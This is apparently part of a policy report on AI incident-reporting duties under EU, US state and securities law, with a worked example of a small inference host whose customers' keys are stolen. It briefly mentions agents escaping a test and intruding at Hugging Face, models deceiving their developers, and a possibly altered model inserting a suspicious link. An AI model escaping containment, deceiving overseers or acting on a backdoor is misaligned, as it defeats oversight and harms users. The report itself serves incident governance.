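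The incident-reporting duty in Article 73 of the AI Act seems to be in force but to cover almost no systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change the date of Article 73. It did postpone the article that defines which systems are high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Even after those dates, a system already on the market generally stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. The postponement explains why published summaries disagree about whether Article 73 applies yet. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* records it as in force since 2 August 2026, while Pinsent Masons counted incident reporting among the high-risk rules that legislators had agreed to delay.

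The same delay applies to the parts of the Act that would create the most telemetry. High-risk systems will have to log events automatically, and providers and deployers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A deployer that discovers a serious incident will have to inform the provider immediately. Under the Commission's draft guidance, that means within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The Act originally required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025, but the draft came out only in late September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

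If a second company modifies a high-risk system and becomes its provider, the original provider will also have to supply documentation, describe known limitations and give technical access for testing, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The July amendments added fines for companies that fail to cooperate.

The amendments also gave the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, powers to obtain evidence. It can order a company to keep data, and it can enter the company's premises, copy its records, and fine it for each day it refuses. But except for the very largest online platforms and search engines, these powers cover only systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. National authorities handle products assembled from several vendors' components, where the evidence is most scattered.

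### The code for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

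The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports, but a voluntary code of practice does. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the deadlines as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) counts the theft of a model's weights as such a breach. A developer can reject the code and comply with the Act in another way.

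The code suits supply chains better than Article 73 does. Developers that sign it must give downstream companies and users a way to report incidents, and must look for incidents in news reports and research, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The developers' own reports must cover the chain of events and the root cause, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A developer whose model runs on another company's machines may lack the records these reports require.

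### Cybersecurity law reaches further

NIS2 and DORA deal with break-ins more directly because companies don't have to wait until an AI system hurts someone to report one. Under a 2024 regulation implementing NIS2, a suspected malicious breach of the confidentiality of a cloud provider's data is a significant incident. The regulation also requires cloud providers to keep security logs, although each firm decides for how long. Many inference hosts would probably qualify as cloud providers. But NIS2 generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover, even if they hold keys for thousands of larger companies.

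DORA places the reporting duty on the financial firm that depends on the supplier. A bank must report a major incident even if the supplier was entirely at fault, so its contract has to require the supplier to help after an incident. Banks must also keep a register of their technology suppliers, which supervisors could use to find widely shared vendors like those in Leytes's simulation. To limit duplication, a financial firm will report an AI incident again under the AI Act only if the incident involves fundamental rights, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

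These deadlines mostly run from when a company becomes aware of an incident. A company with good monitoring therefore has to report sooner than one that notices nothing, which can discourage monitoring. Requiring companies to keep logs reduces this problem only if someone reads the logs.

### California and New York

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. If an intruder steals or alters such a model's weights, the law treats this as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The law also counts catastrophic harm, loss of control that injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The July intrusion at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test, probably would not qualify, because it injured nobody and the law excludes deception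 in tests designed to elicit it.

New York's RAISE Act will take much the same approach from 1 January 2027. Amendments signed in March aligned it with California's law and put New York's financial regulator in charge of enforcement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, identifies the 72-hour deadline as one remaining difference.

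An incident report in New York needs only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Those details are enough to alert a regulator, but an investigator would need the logs. New York's governor also agreed that a developer may describe the limits of its knowledge when an unrelated company has modified its model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This concession is realistic, but it means reports will be least informative for models that have passed through several companies.

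### What 1,901 incidents reveal about corporate disclosure

Listed companies in the United States must promptly report any cyber incident that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they must describe their main risks in annual and quarterly filings. The incident rule covers systems that a company uses as well as those it owns, so a company may have to report a break-in at a supplier. For a very large company, though, the loss of one supplier's data may be too small to matter to investors.

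In *Whose Risks Count?* (November 2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues tested how well the risks companies describe in SEC filings match what goes wrong. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and kept the 1,901 for which a company involved had filed with the SEC both before and after the incident. Two Claude models sorted the incidents and filings into 24 types of risk. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model agreed closely with a human coder.

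| When did the company mention this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

The companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. They did better on system failures, which include security vulnerabilities, errors and unreliable behaviour. The share of these failures that went unmentioned fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. Disinformation and other harms to society went unmentioned 98% of the time, probably because they do little damage to the company.

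Companies that had provided the AI system involved in an incident were more likely to have warned of that type of risk beforehand than companies that had only deployed it (58% of incidents compared with 24%). Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss problems such as a provider changing its model without notice.

The study counts a general warning about attacks on AI systems as disclosure of a later attack, even though customers can't learn from it which system failed. Even if any mention of an AI harm counted, 26% of incidents would have gone unmentioned. The study also leaves out privately held companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

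The databases rely on press coverage, so a compromise that nobody noticed appears in neither the databases nor the filings. Most of the incidents were not break-ins, and the study does not test whether companies obeyed the four-day rule. It is good evidence that risk disclosures are a poor source of incident reports, but much weaker evidence about how many compromises companies conceal.

### Voluntary sharing

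A company may share more than the law requires, particularly details that could help others immediately, such as an attacker's network address. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share such details with one another or the government. Congress has kept the act in force through short extensions (Foundation for Defense of Democracies, 2026). The current extension expires on 11 December 2026, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026). Associations of infrastructure operators have asked Congress for a ten-year renewal, citing threats from AI (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

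In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) published a playbook for sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It describes what companies can send, what protections apply and how the agency uses what it receives. Taking part is voluntary, and the playbook's publication doesn't show that companies use it.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Several industries already have such centres, which companies use to exchange warnings. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI centre and the White House cyber office. In February 2026 a CISA official said that discussions were continuing and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center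 is in development, CISA official says* (2026). There has been no clear sign since then that the centre has opened.

IT-ISAC, the information-sharing centre for technology companies, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government should build on existing centres. It has an obvious interest in that outcome, but a stolen cloud key is much the same problem whether or not the account runs AI models, and a separate centre for AI could divide the evidence further.

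Other American rules and responsibilities are also unsettled. President Trump's AI task force met on 12 November and discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. It also discussed standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share security information, but it adopted no rule. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) notes that CISA has been absent from public discussion of the group, although it is the agency with the most relevant experience. A report covered in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) proposes putting CISA in charge of protecting AI companies and data centres.

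In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers. The forum announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could help them recognise the same attacker on several services. It is less help to small hosts and makers of connecting software, which are not members.

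Britain and the EU rely mainly on general cybersecurity channels. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre collects and circulates warnings, and the EU's national response teams exchange them through a common network. Either channel could pass on a warning about a compromised AI vendor.

There is little public evidence of how much AI telemetry any of these bodies passes on, or how fast. The number of threat indicators shared through the older American system for exchanging them automatically fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, according to a 2024 report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. In the Hugging Face case, the decisive exchange of server names and credentials took place directly between the two companies.

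### A small host loses its customers' keys

Suppose an inference host in the EU has 30 staff, €6 million in turnover and 400 business customers. An intruder copies the keys its customers have stored there. A week later, a retailer's assistant, which runs on the host's copy of an open-weight model, starts including a link to an unfamiliar website in a few answers. No shopper has reported a loss, and nobody knows whether the two events are connected.

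| Rule | Must the host report? | Must the retailer report? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | No. It is not the provider of a high-risk system | No. A shopping assistant is not high-risk |
| AI Act, Article 55 | No. It did not develop the model | No |
| NIS2 | Probably not. It is too small | Probably not. Most retail is outside the listed sectors |
| DORA | No. It is not a financial firm | No |
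| SB 53 and RAISE | No. It does not develop frontier models | No |
| SEC rule | No. It is not a listed company | Only if it is listed and the incident matters to investors |
| EU data protection law | Yes, to the affected customers, if the intruder reached personal data it handles for them | Within 72 hours, to the data protection authority, if shoppers' data was exposed and they face a risk |

The open-weight model's developer probably has nothing to report either. Its published weights are intact, and it has no view of the host's copy.

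Data protection law is the most likely to apply, but reporting under it depends on records that may be missing. If someone used a stolen key to open a store of chat transcripts, the host must tell the retailer without undue delay. Without logs, the host may not know whether anyone opened the store, and could convince itself that it had nothing to report.

Changing one fact can change the reporting duties. If the host had 60 staff, it would probably have to warn a national response team within 24 hours and, where appropriate, tell the customers whose service the incident could affect. If the deployer were a bank and the model supported a critical service, DORA would probably require a report once the bank had classified the incident as major. Even proof that the link had led shoppers to a fraudster would not make the assistant high-risk, so Article 73 would not apply even after December 2027.

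The odd behaviour is harder to report than the theft, because none of these laws has a category for a model that may have been altered. The retailer could still tell the host and the model's developer, and probably should. The host could warn all 400 customers that day, and a contract with a 24-hour notice term would require it to.

### Should companies have to report more?

The Commission says incident reporting is meant to detect risks early, establish accountability and allow quick action. The case for early detection is strong when an intruder attacks several companies, because a response team that received reports from three hosts in the same week could connect them. Mandatory reports in a common format would also produce better statistics than databases assembled from news stories. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries at American mines fell after operators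 had to publish safety records in their financial filings. That result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to backdoors, because a good one is much harder to recognise and count than a mine injury.

Companies object to the cost and duplication of reporting, and Taylor Wessing describes similar worries about the EU's draft guidance. If 100 of the host's 400 customers each spent ten hours on a report, they would spend 1,000 hours describing one break-in. One report from the host would take less time, but it would leave out what only the customers can see, such as the strange link. A short first notice from the host, followed by questions to the customers that seem affected, would avoid most of the work. The AI Act already allows an incomplete first report.

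There is also some evidence that pressure to disclose produces uninformative disclosures. Earlier studies found that companies that warned of cybersecurity risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began including such warnings regardless of their exposure, and the link weakened, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. Those warnings concerned possible risks, so the lesson applies only partly to reports of actual incidents. But a low reporting threshold could similarly lead companies to file many defensive notices, especially if they can be fined for staying silent but not for over-reporting.

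Legal risk discourages companies from reporting frankly. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal explains, but a customer's lawyer could still use the report against the company. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security has revived a council in which infrastructure companies discuss threats, but without the liability protection that its predecessor offered. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* quotes the organization's security chief, who wants the government to fix this lack of protection. Protecting what a company says in a report is easier to justify than protecting the company from liability for negligence that the report describes.

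Publishing details too early can help attackers, particularly while other companies still run the same flawed software. That is a good reason to delay public disclosure, but it hardly applies to confidential reports. Serious-incident reports under the AI Act go to authorities, and the SEC lets companies leave out technical details that would hinder their response. If an authority doesn't pass on the warning, however, other companies may stay exposed. Under Article 73, national authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately, but they have no deadline for warning other companies that use the same supplier.
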